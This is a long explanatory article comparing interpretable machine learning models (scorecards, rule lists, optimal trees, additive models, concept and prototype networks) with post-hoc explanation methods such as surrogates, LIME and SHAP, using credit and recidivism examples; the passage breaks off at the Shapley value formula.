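# Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations of black boxes: the accuracy trade-off and the missing shared test data

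## Two ways to make a model's decisions understandable

Lenders, courts and hospitals use machine learning models to predict which borrowers will default, which defendants will reoffend and which patients are ill. The people affected by these predictions, and the people who have to act on them, often want to know how the model reached them. Researchers can build an *interpretable model*, whose form is restricted so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Or they can build whatever model predicts best, however complicated, and then use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of its behaviour. Both approaches are called "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", often interchangeably, and their supporters have disagreed for years over which one should be used for important decisions.

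### One loan application, two models

For a public competition in 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 real applications for home equity credit, which is borrowing secured on the applicant's house. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), each record has 23 features from credit bureau files and one label showing whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at any point in the 24 months after the account opened.

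*FasterRisk* (2022) presents an algorithm that searches for short scorecards with whole-number points. On the FICO data it produced this one:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: value missing (coded −8 or lower) | −4 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or lower | +2 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or lower | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or lower | +3 |

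A second table converts the total into a predicted risk of default: 24.4% for 2 points, 50.0% for 5, 75.5% for 8 and 86.8% for 10. An applicant with an inquiry three weeks ago, 20 satisfactory accounts and an external risk estimate of 68 gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points, which is a predicted risk of 75.5%, and the bank refuses. Anyone can redo the sum by hand and see that an estimate of 75 would have lowered the total to 5 and the risk to 50%.

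A reader can also find oddities on the card. The FICO data use the code −7 for an applicant with no inquiries. Because −7 is lower than 0, the card as printed gives that applicant the same two penalty points as someone who applied for credit three weeks ago. The data may support this, or it may be an accident of the coding, but a loan officer can spot it and ask about it either way.

Suppose the bank instead uses an ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The same applicant gets a predicted risk of, say, 78%. The bank could print every tree, but nobody could hold them all in mind. So it runs SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a post-hoc method that gives each of the 23 features a share of the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. An explanation that gives one score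 per feature is called a *feature attribution*. The bank might then write in the refusal letter that the low risk estimate added 25 percentage points to the predicted risk and the recent inquiry added 6 (the numbers are invented).

The letter looks a lot like the scorecard, but the points on the card are the calculation that produced the decision, while the SHAP shares in the letter come from a second calculation about the model's prediction. The shares add up to that prediction, but they describe only this applicant and don't give the risk at an estimate of 75.

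*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes a credit agency that sends customers notices praising their low credit usage while warning them about having fewer than five open accounts. The paper treats this as seemingly contradictory advice. The two statements can both be true, because usage is a proportion of the customer's credit limit and a new account raises that limit. But the notices don't show how much either factor affects the score, so the customer can't tell what to do.

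### Black boxes, faithfulness and plausibility

The ensemble in the example is a *black box*. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the term for both a function too complicated for any person to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. The ensemble is the first kind, so publishing it would not make it comprehensible. Her example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

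Readability is also a matter of degree. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue for a continuous spectrum that depends on the reader's background knowledge as well as on the model. A decision tree with four branches is readable, but one with four thousand is not. What makes a model readable also varies with the subject. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For a table of loan data, the usual constraint is a small number of terms, but restricting an image classifier to a few pixels would not help people understand it.

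*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and *plausibility* is how closely it matches the reasons people expect. An explanation can easily have one without the other. A loan officer expects missed payments to count against a borrower, so a letter that lists missed payments as the reason will sound right even if the ensemble hardly used them. If the ensemble has picked up an absurd pattern, a faithful explanation of it will sound absurd.

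Explanations also differ in how much they cover. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses the standard terms *local* for an explanation of a single output and *global* for an explanation of the whole model's behaviour. SHAP shares for one applicant are local. A partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, is global. The scorecard provides both kinds of explanation, since the card is the whole model and the applicant's sum is the single decision. With the ensemble, the bank has to get each kind separately, and two explanations of the same model may not be fully consistent.

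### The dispute

Rudin's thesis is that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models. She argues that the extra accuracy of black boxes is often not there, at least where the features mean something to begin with, and that an explanation which matched a black box perfectly would make the black box redundant, so that every actual explanation must be wrong somewhere. She has practical complaints as well. A judge who wants to allow for an unusually serious crime cannot tell how far to adjust a black-box score, and may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (That last one is an argument against long questionnaires as much as against black boxes.)

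Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Quotations of her thesis tend to omit its limits. Rudin and her coauthors see little need for interpretability in advertising, for instance, or in tasks where a person can check and correct the output afterwards.

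Defenders of post-hoc explanation answer that complex models are often more accurate and that many are already in use. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system cannot rebuild it as a scorecard, but can run an explanation method on it. Sokol and Flach see the appeal of methods that work on almost any existing model, though they doubt that any one method suits every model equally well. Hatherley and colleagues point out that doctors rely on one another's judgement even though the reasons they give do not reproduce the mental process behind it. They add that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how a system will behave. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a reply to Rudin, concedes that post-hoc explanations can mislead. It proposes to refine and systematically validate them, much as the sciences have learned to manage the biases of human experts. This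 proposal is reasonable if there is something to validate the explanations against.

Eight years later, the two sides still disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that Rudin's distinction organises the field, but adds that "the accuracy claim must be tested, not assumed" for interpretable models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) dismisses post-hoc explanations as approximations of a system's outputs, made by a mechanism "with no formal connection to the original model".

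Some explanation methods do have a formal connection to the model they explain. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove that if a model's features are statistically independent, adding up its partial dependence curves gives the best summary of the model among all sums of one-feature functions. This connection no longer holds when features depend on one another, as they almost always do in real tabular data.

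The same study used real datasets to compare black boxes with an *additive model*, an interpretable model whose output is a sum of separate functions of the features. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and the additive model averaged 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Selbæk and Hammer consider this some evidence against Rudin's view, but not conclusive. The evidence is weaker because their additive model had no terms for pairs of features, which interpretable models can include.

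### A chart without data

In 2016, the US military's research agency DARPA published a chart illustrating the idea that readable models must predict worse. The chart, part of a call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI, plots types of model with learning performance on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at one end, as the most accurate and least explainable, decision trees are at the other, and everything else is in between.

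Rudin points out that the chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks what experiment could have produced it, since comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would hardly be fair. Her larger objection is that the chart represents each algorithm as running only once on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at the results, repair the data and run the model again, and an interpretable model makes those repairs easier.

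DARPA presented its chart of performance against explainability as notional. The programme's slides, in Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, label the horizontal axis "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* calls the figure a "notional graph" and says only that there "seems to be" a tension between performance and explainability. The word "notional" was still on the chart when DARPA's Matt Turek showed it again in 2021, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The programme aimed for more explainable models with a high level of performance. It funded work on interpretable models as well as on modified neural networks and on methods that infer a simple model from a black box's behaviour.

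Later papers repeated the chart without the caution. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight versions of the trade-off chart from papers published between 2019 and 2023. One of their objections is that the charts give each type of model a fixed place on the explainability axis, which ignores the difference between a small decision tree and an enormous one.

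People who assume the trade-off exists stop checking for it. Rudin gives the FICO competition as an example. By her account, the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards, because they did not expect an interpretable model to be good enough. FICO's announcement of the winners instead describes the task as building models "with both high accuracy and explainability". A team that included Rudin entered an additive model and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance on these data between interpretable models and black boxes explained afterwards. Her report covers one dataset and comes from a competitor, but the chart was not based on any measurements.

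### Scoring a prediction and scoring an explanation

The accuracy of the entries was the easy part to judge. An organiser holds back some borrowers' data, runs each model on it and compares the predictions with the label column, which shows who fell 90 days behind. The same test works for a scorecard and an ensemble, and anyone with the data can repeat it.

The explanations had no such column. FICO's judges considered how useful an explanation was to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through it. Both criteria are sensible, but a quick and useful explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Sokol and Flach describe the same imbalance across the field, where engineers can measure, report and compare predictive performance universally but judge explanations by ad hoc measures.

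DARPA tested explanations on people. Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that the effectiveness of an explanation depends on how it helps its users. Their evaluations therefore compared people working with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and measured satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and trust. Such tests show whether an explanation helps, but a plausible explanation that misrepresents the model could still do well on satisfaction, and perhaps on trust.

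Selbæk and Hammer tested five automatic measures for evaluating explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling their values, then recorded whether each measure ranked the intact version higher. Two measures nearly always did. Two others, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, did so only about a third of the time. Those two were never meant to measure faithfulness, though benchmark suites report them alongside measures that are. The fifth usually ranked the intact explanation above the noisy one but below the shuffled one. The test works because damage makes an explanation worse by construction, but it cannot show that the original explanation was right.

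Correct explanations to test against are hard to obtain. A lender's records show who defaulted but not why. Even a complete history of each borrower's troubles would explain only the default, while a refused applicant wants to know why the model refused them, and two models can refuse the same person for different reasons. Researchers disagree about whether a correct explanation should match the causes of default or the model's computation. The scorecard's computation is written on the card. To check SHAP's explanations of the ensemble, the bank would need an independent account of how the ensemble works, and if people could read that account, the bank would not need SHAP.

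A dataset with *humanly meaningful features* is easily mistaken for a *dataset with known explanations*, which would fill this gap. The FICO data have meaningful features, because a number of accounts or a risk estimate means something by itself, while a single pixel or a single sample of a sound recording does not. Rudin has this property in mind when she claims that simple models do well on structured data, and it makes a short scorecard possible. But the FICO data don't have known explanations, which would require each case to come with a stated correct explanation as well as a label. A dataset can have either property without the other. For example, a researcher who labels images solely by whether a small square appears in one corner knows exactly which pixels determine the label, although no pixel means anything by itself.

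A *validation set* is a portion of the data that engineers keep out of training and use to choose a model's settings, such as the number of trees in the ensemble. The term causes more confusion because it sounds like data for checking explanations. With 2,000 borrowers set aside in this way, the bank can test whether 300 trees predict better than 500, but it can't check the refusal letter, because the set has the same columns as the rest of the data and none of them records the correct explanation.

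## How interpretable models supply their own explanations

The algorithm that built the FICO scorecard could only return short scorecards, and similar restrictions on the fitting procedure make other interpretable models readable. Rudin and colleagues describe the general optimisation problem as minimising the average error plus C times a penalty for being hard to read, using only models that obey a fixed constraint on form. A larger C gives a more readable model and usually more errors on the training data. For tabular data, the restriction can limit the number of conditions, as in rule lists and trees, or how features combine, as in additive models. The restriction has to apply inside a neural network when the data are images.

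### A rule list for predicting rearrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS. From the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model, which predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

| Rule | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
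| 1 | Male and aged 18 to 20 | Rearrest |
| 2 | Otherwise: aged 21 to 23, with 2 or 3 prior offences | Rearrest |
| 3 | Otherwise: more than 3 prior offences | Rearrest |
| Default | Everyone else | No rearrest |

The first rule in the list that fits a defendant determines the prediction and is also its explanation. The list predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and anyone can see this difference and object to it. The list is also crude, since it treats a defendant with 4 prior offences exactly like one with 40.

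CORELS starts from a stock of yes-or-no conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20", and combinations of two such conditions. The Broward data gave about 122 of them, enough for 1.8 million different lists of three rules and more than 10^20 lists of ten. The algorithm gives each list a score, and lower is better:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in the model. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 defendants in each run.

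CORELS can avoid trying every list because it builds them from the top, and later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of defendants. Its score is 0.33 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.345. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of all defendants, that list will score at least 0.34 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.35, whatever rules follow. CORELS therefore discards every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has examined or discarded every list, the best one found is provably optimal. According to Rudin, the search took less than a minute on the Broward data.

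The proof covers only the training data and the conditions the researchers supplied. Angelino and colleagues chose the age bands, with finer divisions among young defendants than in the original data. They also ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. Seven runs gave essentially the list above but with an age band of 21 to 22 in the second rule, and three gave a list with an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25. When they allowed only age and prior offences, all ten runs gave the same two rules.

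Lists stay this short only when the penalty for each added rule, λ, is high. On records of police stops in New York, a λ of 0.04 produced two rules in under a second, and a λ of 0.01 produced three in 70 seconds. At 0.0025, the lists had between six and ten rules and the search took almost 27 minutes. To understand the tenth rule of such a list, a reader has to remember that none of the first nine applied. Longer lists also varied more between runs.

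### COMPAS and the typing errors

COMPAS makes the same kind of prediction from a 137-item questionnaire, including whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested and how often the defendant has moved house. It was about as accurate as CORELS in Angelino and colleagues' test (66.0% against 66.5%). Rudin's comparison lists more than 130 inputs for COMPAS and three for the rule list: age, prior offences and sex.

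COMPAS's owner, equivant, disputes this count. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only", but doesn't list the six. The published formula for the violence score has five terms (two ages and three subscales), but the subscales summarize questionnaire answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that this score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items.

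The count matters for Rudin's argument about typing errors. If clerks mistype each input with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n inputs is 1 − 0.99^n:

| Inputs | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 3 (the rule list) | 3% |
| 26 (the COMPAS violence score, at most) | 23% |
| 130 (Rudin's figure for COMPAS) | 73% |

Rudin's claim that more than half of all forms contain an error is therefore right for the questionnaire but too high for the violence score. The score is still nearly eight times as exposed to such errors as the rule list. Many errors don't affect the prediction. On the rule list, recording a man of 40 as 41 changes nothing, but recording 1 prior offence as 11 reverses the prediction. Nobody outside the company can check which errors would change a COMPAS score, because its weights are secret.

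Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that people can criticise the CORELS list because they can see what it computes. They don't recommend that courts adopt it.

### Optimal trees

A rule list is a lopsided decision tree in which one side of every split leads directly to a prediction. An ordinary tree can keep splitting on both sides, which makes it more flexible but much harder to optimise.

Since the 1980s, most software has built decision trees greedily. It picks the question that best separates the cases, then the best question within each resulting group, and never revises an earlier choice. This can fail badly. Suppose borrowers default when they have either a new job or a new address, but not when they have both or neither. If half of the borrowers have a new job, half have a new address, and the two are unrelated, neither question alone separates defaulters from the rest. A greedy algorithm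 then has no basis for choosing either question, although the two together predict default perfectly. Rudin complains that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, add that users cannot tell how far a greedy tree is from the best one.

The GOSDT algorithm minimises a decision tree's error plus λ times its number of leaves, the end points where the tree makes a prediction. Each question splits the records into two groups, and finding the best tree for each group is a smaller problem of the same kind. GOSDT identifies each smaller problem by the records it contains, so if "under 25, then employed" and "employed, then under 25" lead to the same people, it solves that problem only once. It also discards unfinished trees that can no longer beat the best one found, as CORELS does with rule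 lists.

Some earlier optimal methods saved time by limiting where a tree could split a numerical feature. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut reduced the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT considers every split point, but the search can be slow. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reports that GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds on bicycle rental data, while SPLIT, which gets similar results but doesn't guarantee an optimal tree, took about 10. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that optimise for small models took significantly longer to train. The developer spends the extra time during training, and everyone who reads the model afterwards benefits from a smaller tree.

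### Additive models, term by term

Trees and rule lists give everyone in a group the same prediction, while an additive model can let risk change gradually with each feature. COMPAS may be an additive model. Its documentation describes a score that falls in a straight line with age, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found a different pattern in the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal history. These scores fall by 0.056 a year until age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. The researchers conjecture that COMPAS adds up a separate function of each input and that the function for age is not a straight line. With a published additive model, they could have looked at the age curve directly.

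The general formula is:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant, each f_i is a function of one feature, and each f_ij is a function of a pair of features. The function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%.

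*InterpretML* (2019) presents a widely used version called the explainable boosting machine. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training procedure. The algorithm first sorts each feature's values into bins and grows a shallow decision tree on the first feature alone. It multiplies the tree's predictions by a small number, the learning rate, and keeps the result as a rough first version of f_1. It then grows a tree on the second feature to correct some of the remaining error, and cycles through all the features this way many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. In ordinary boosting, a tree can use several features, so the trees don't reduce to one curve per feature.

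The machine also looks for useful pairs of features and adds a function for each pair. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025), the machine repeats the fitting on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves to make them more stable.

Suppose the applicant from the FICO example also uses 70% of the available card credit. An additive model might score the application like this (the contributions are invented, and those of all other features are zero):

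| Term | Contribution to log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant b | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| External risk estimate of 68 | +0.62 | 0.72 |
| Inquiry three weeks ago | +0.30 | 1.02 |
| 20 satisfactory accounts | −0.12 | 0.90 |
| 70% of card credit in use | +0.20 | 1.10 |
| Pair: risk estimate of 68 and 70% of credit in use | +0.10 | 1.20 |

Log-odds of 1.20 correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.20), or 77%. The additive model also gives the risk at an estimate of 75, which the SHAP shares in the refusal letter did not. If the curve for the estimate gives +0.05 at 75 and the pair function gives +0.02, the total log-odds fall to 0.55 and the predicted risk to 63%.

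### When pairs get in the way

That calculation required two lookups because the risk estimate appears in two terms. The model doesn't divide the pair's 0.10 between the risk estimate and the card use. This is a small nuisance with one pair, but explainable boosting machines used about 15 pairs on average in the experiments of *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026). In one model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour was spread over a curve and seven heatmaps, and each heatmap showed how the hour combines with another feature.

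The same study proposes replacing the heatmaps with several curves per feature, each for a stated condition. At 8 am, for instance, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Twenty-five people answered questions about how a change in the hour affects the prediction. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% right with a curve and heatmaps. Everyone saw the two displays in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference. More worrying, people got almost half of the answers wrong even with the conditional curves, although about half of the participants described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning.

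Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that pair functions are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's model limits each pair function to one smooth hill or valley. For one Titanic passenger, a version with three such functions gives total log-odds of survival of −1.92, or a 13% chance, and a single function contributes nearly all of that total. But the model Koike compared with others for accuracy had 15 functions, which is again a lot to read.

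### When features overlap

Additive models can make the same predictions but give different explanations when features carry the same information. Suppose a lender records both the number of accounts and the number of satisfactory accounts, and the two are nearly always equal. One model could add 0.30 to an applicant's risk score for the first and 0 for the second. Another could add 0.90 for the first and subtract 0.60 for the second. Both add 0.30 in total and make the same predictions for everyone whose two numbers match, but a refusal letter based on the second model would count having many accounts against the applicant and the same accounts being satisfactory in their favor.

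This is called *concurvity*, meaning that some combination of functions of the features is constant or nearly so, and adding it to the model's curves hardly changes the predictions. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) tested its effect on neural additive models, in which a small neural network produces each curve. They created datasets in which the outcome equalled the first of two features and the second had no effect, then trained the model from 40 random starting points on each. The model found the right feature when the two were independent but used both when they were identical.

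Their fix adds a penalty for correlation between the curves. With identical features, the penalised model relied on an arbitrary one of them. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, it picked the right one more often. In another test, where one feature was the absolute value of the other, the penalty reduced the correlation between the curves from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, object that curves with no linear correlation can still depend on each other in other ways. They also generated data with seven features, of which only the first, fifth and sixth directly affected the outcome. A model using those three had an average error of 0.528. Replacing the fifth feature with the third, which they had used to build the fifth, gave an error of 0.539. The difference is about as large as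 the variation between training runs, so accuracy gives little help in choosing between the two models. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

The explainable boosting machine is probably less erratic than the neural additive models used in these experiments. It cycles through the features in small steps, so two identical features should end up with roughly equal shares of the effect. A reader who looks at only one of the two curves will then underestimate their combined effect. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (2023) also reports that redundant features can produce spurious pair terms in these machines, and proposes selecting features more carefully before fitting.

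The curves are still faithful to the model, because they show exactly what it adds up, but reading them as facts about borrowers is a mistake. Even with a single stable set of curves, a suppressor variable can have a steep curve although it is unrelated to the outcome, because it cancels noise in another feature.

### Concepts inside a neural network

A curve for each pixel of a photograph would explain nothing, so for images Rudin and colleagues recommend neural networks that separate out recognisable concepts or compare new cases with old ones.

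*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) takes the first route. One part of the network estimates a set of named concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the label from those estimates alone. For photographs of 200 bird species, the paper uses 112 concepts, such as wing colour. For knee X-rays, it uses clinical signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs. If the second part is a weighted sum, its explanation lists each concept's contribution, like that of an additive model. A radiologist who disagrees with the estimate for bone spurs can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. However, somebody has to label the concepts in the training images.

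A concept bottleneck model shows how concepts lead to its prediction, but the step from pixels to concepts is still a black box. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used post-hoc methods to find which parts of an image influenced each concept. Those parts often did not correspond to anything meaningful. For example, a network can learn to infer the colour of a bird's wing from its head because the two go together in the training photographs.

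The concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as *leakage*. The network usually passes on a score such as 0.03 or 0.08 instead of a plain "no", and these small differences can encode extra information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The two concepts were whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images that contained neither. The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so accuracy should have been about 50%, but the model did clearly better. Its explanation would have misled readers into believing that it classified a 7 as odd because of how little the digit resembled a 4 or a 5.

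Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops this leakage, but the model then loses accuracy if the named concepts are not sufficient for the task. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) rounds the scores, lets the estimate of each concept depend on the others, and adds a separate, unnamed channel for whatever the concepts miss. Part of the model therefore remains unreadable, but the unnamed information is no longer mixed into the score for a named concept such as "bone spurs".

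### Prototypes and what counts as similar

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) presented in *This Looks Like That*, classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The network divides a photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It also learns ten such lists, called prototypes, for each bird species. Training repeatedly replaces each prototype with the list for the closest patch in a real photograph of that species, so that people can see the patch it stands for. To classify a new photograph, the network finds the patch closest to each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score and adds up the weighted scores for each species.

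A reader sees pairs of pictures with a number beside each. For example, a patch of the new bird looks like a patch of a known sparrow, and the number shows how many points this adds for "sparrow". These points determine the prediction. But the network measures similarity between lists of numbers, so people have to guess from the pictures what the two patches share, which could be the shape of the beak, the colour or the blur in the background. The model also has 2,000 prototypes for 200 species, so a person can follow one decision but hardly the whole model.

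Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed how far the two kinds of similarity can diverge. They added noise to photographs that was too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet then matched prototypes to patches that looked nothing like them. Artifacts from ordinary JPEG compression could also mislead the network. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, asked people to rate the similarity of the matched pairs and found that their ratings often differed from the model's.

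One repair is to test what a match is based on. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, change the colour, shape, texture or contrast of an image and measure how much the similarity score drops. If it drops only when the colour changes, the match is based on colour. A later network, PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), is designed to prevent the problem during training. It is trained on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph to assign matching patches to the same prototype, which discourages reliance on details that the alterations destroy. The first repair is itself a post-hoc explanation, because it probes a trained network from outside to find out what the network's own explanation means.

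## How post-hoc methods explain a trained model

Most post-hoc methods feed real or altered cases to a trained model and turn its outputs into an explanation. For example, a bank that has already trained an ensemble of trees can no longer restrict its form, but it can run the ensemble on any input, including applicants who don't exist. Other post-hoc methods use the calculations inside the model, as saliency maps do for images and as probes and sparse autoencoders do for language models.

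### Imitating the whole model

The most direct method is to train a second model to imitate the first. The bank takes its applications, replaces the label column with the ensemble's own decisions and fits a small decision tree to them. This tree is a *surrogate model*, a simple model trained to imitate the outputs of a black box. It is a global surrogate because it covers every applicant. The bank can measure how often the tree and the ensemble agree on new applicants. (If it went on to use the tree for its decisions, the tree's accuracy at predicting default would matter too.)

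A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores using race, age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so a linear surrogate can give race some of the weight that belongs to the other two. The surrogate therefore can't show whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

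### LIME

A small tree can rarely imitate a large ensemble everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on imitating it everywhere and introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a separate surrogate around each prediction. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. Represent the text as a row of switches, one for each word, all turned on.
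2. Make several thousand copies of the text with random words switched off, which means deleting them.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words to the outputs. The words' coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

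L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, x is the original text, z is an altered copy and z′ is that copy's row of switches. The weight π_x(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, it is infinite when g uses more than K words, which rules out longer explanations. Like the formula for interpretable models, this one has an error and a penalty for being hard to read, but LIME measures the error against the black box's outputs instead of the true labels.

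Take a two-word film review, "not bad", and a classifier that gives these probabilities that a review is positive (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.80 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| not | 0.30 |
| (empty) | 0.50 |

If all four versions have equal weight, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.275 and adds 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". The full review therefore gets 0.575, well short of 0.80, and "bad" gets a slightly positive score. A sum with one score per word can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "bad". LIME would bring the total closer to 0.80 by giving the empty text less weight, but this limitation would remain. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any linear explanation, even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the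 user.

A rough explanation can still expose a serious fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The researchers then checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and that 99% of those examples were about atheism. The classifier had learned to recognise message headers. The researchers could conclude this without trusting LIME's exact coefficients, because they had checked a word from the explanation against the data.

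Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, point out that switching a feature off is easy in text, where a word can be deleted, but much less clear for other kinds of data. An image classifier can't run on a photograph with a patch missing, so LIME fills the patch with its average colour. This hardly alters a patch of clear sky, so the sky will get a low score even if the classifier depends on it. In a table, LIME sorts each number into a range, and "off" means the value lies in some other range. An explanation for an applicant with an external risk estimate of 68 might therefore be about having an estimate between 64 and 71. If the ensemble's decision changes at 70, the explanation can't show it. Sokol and Flach recommend choosing the ranges with a decision tree that takes the black box's outputs into account, instead of splitting the data into equal quarters.

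### Shapley values

The SHAP shares in the bank's refusal letter come from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the applicant's features, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how much the expected output changes with each. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

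φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain feature i. The function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

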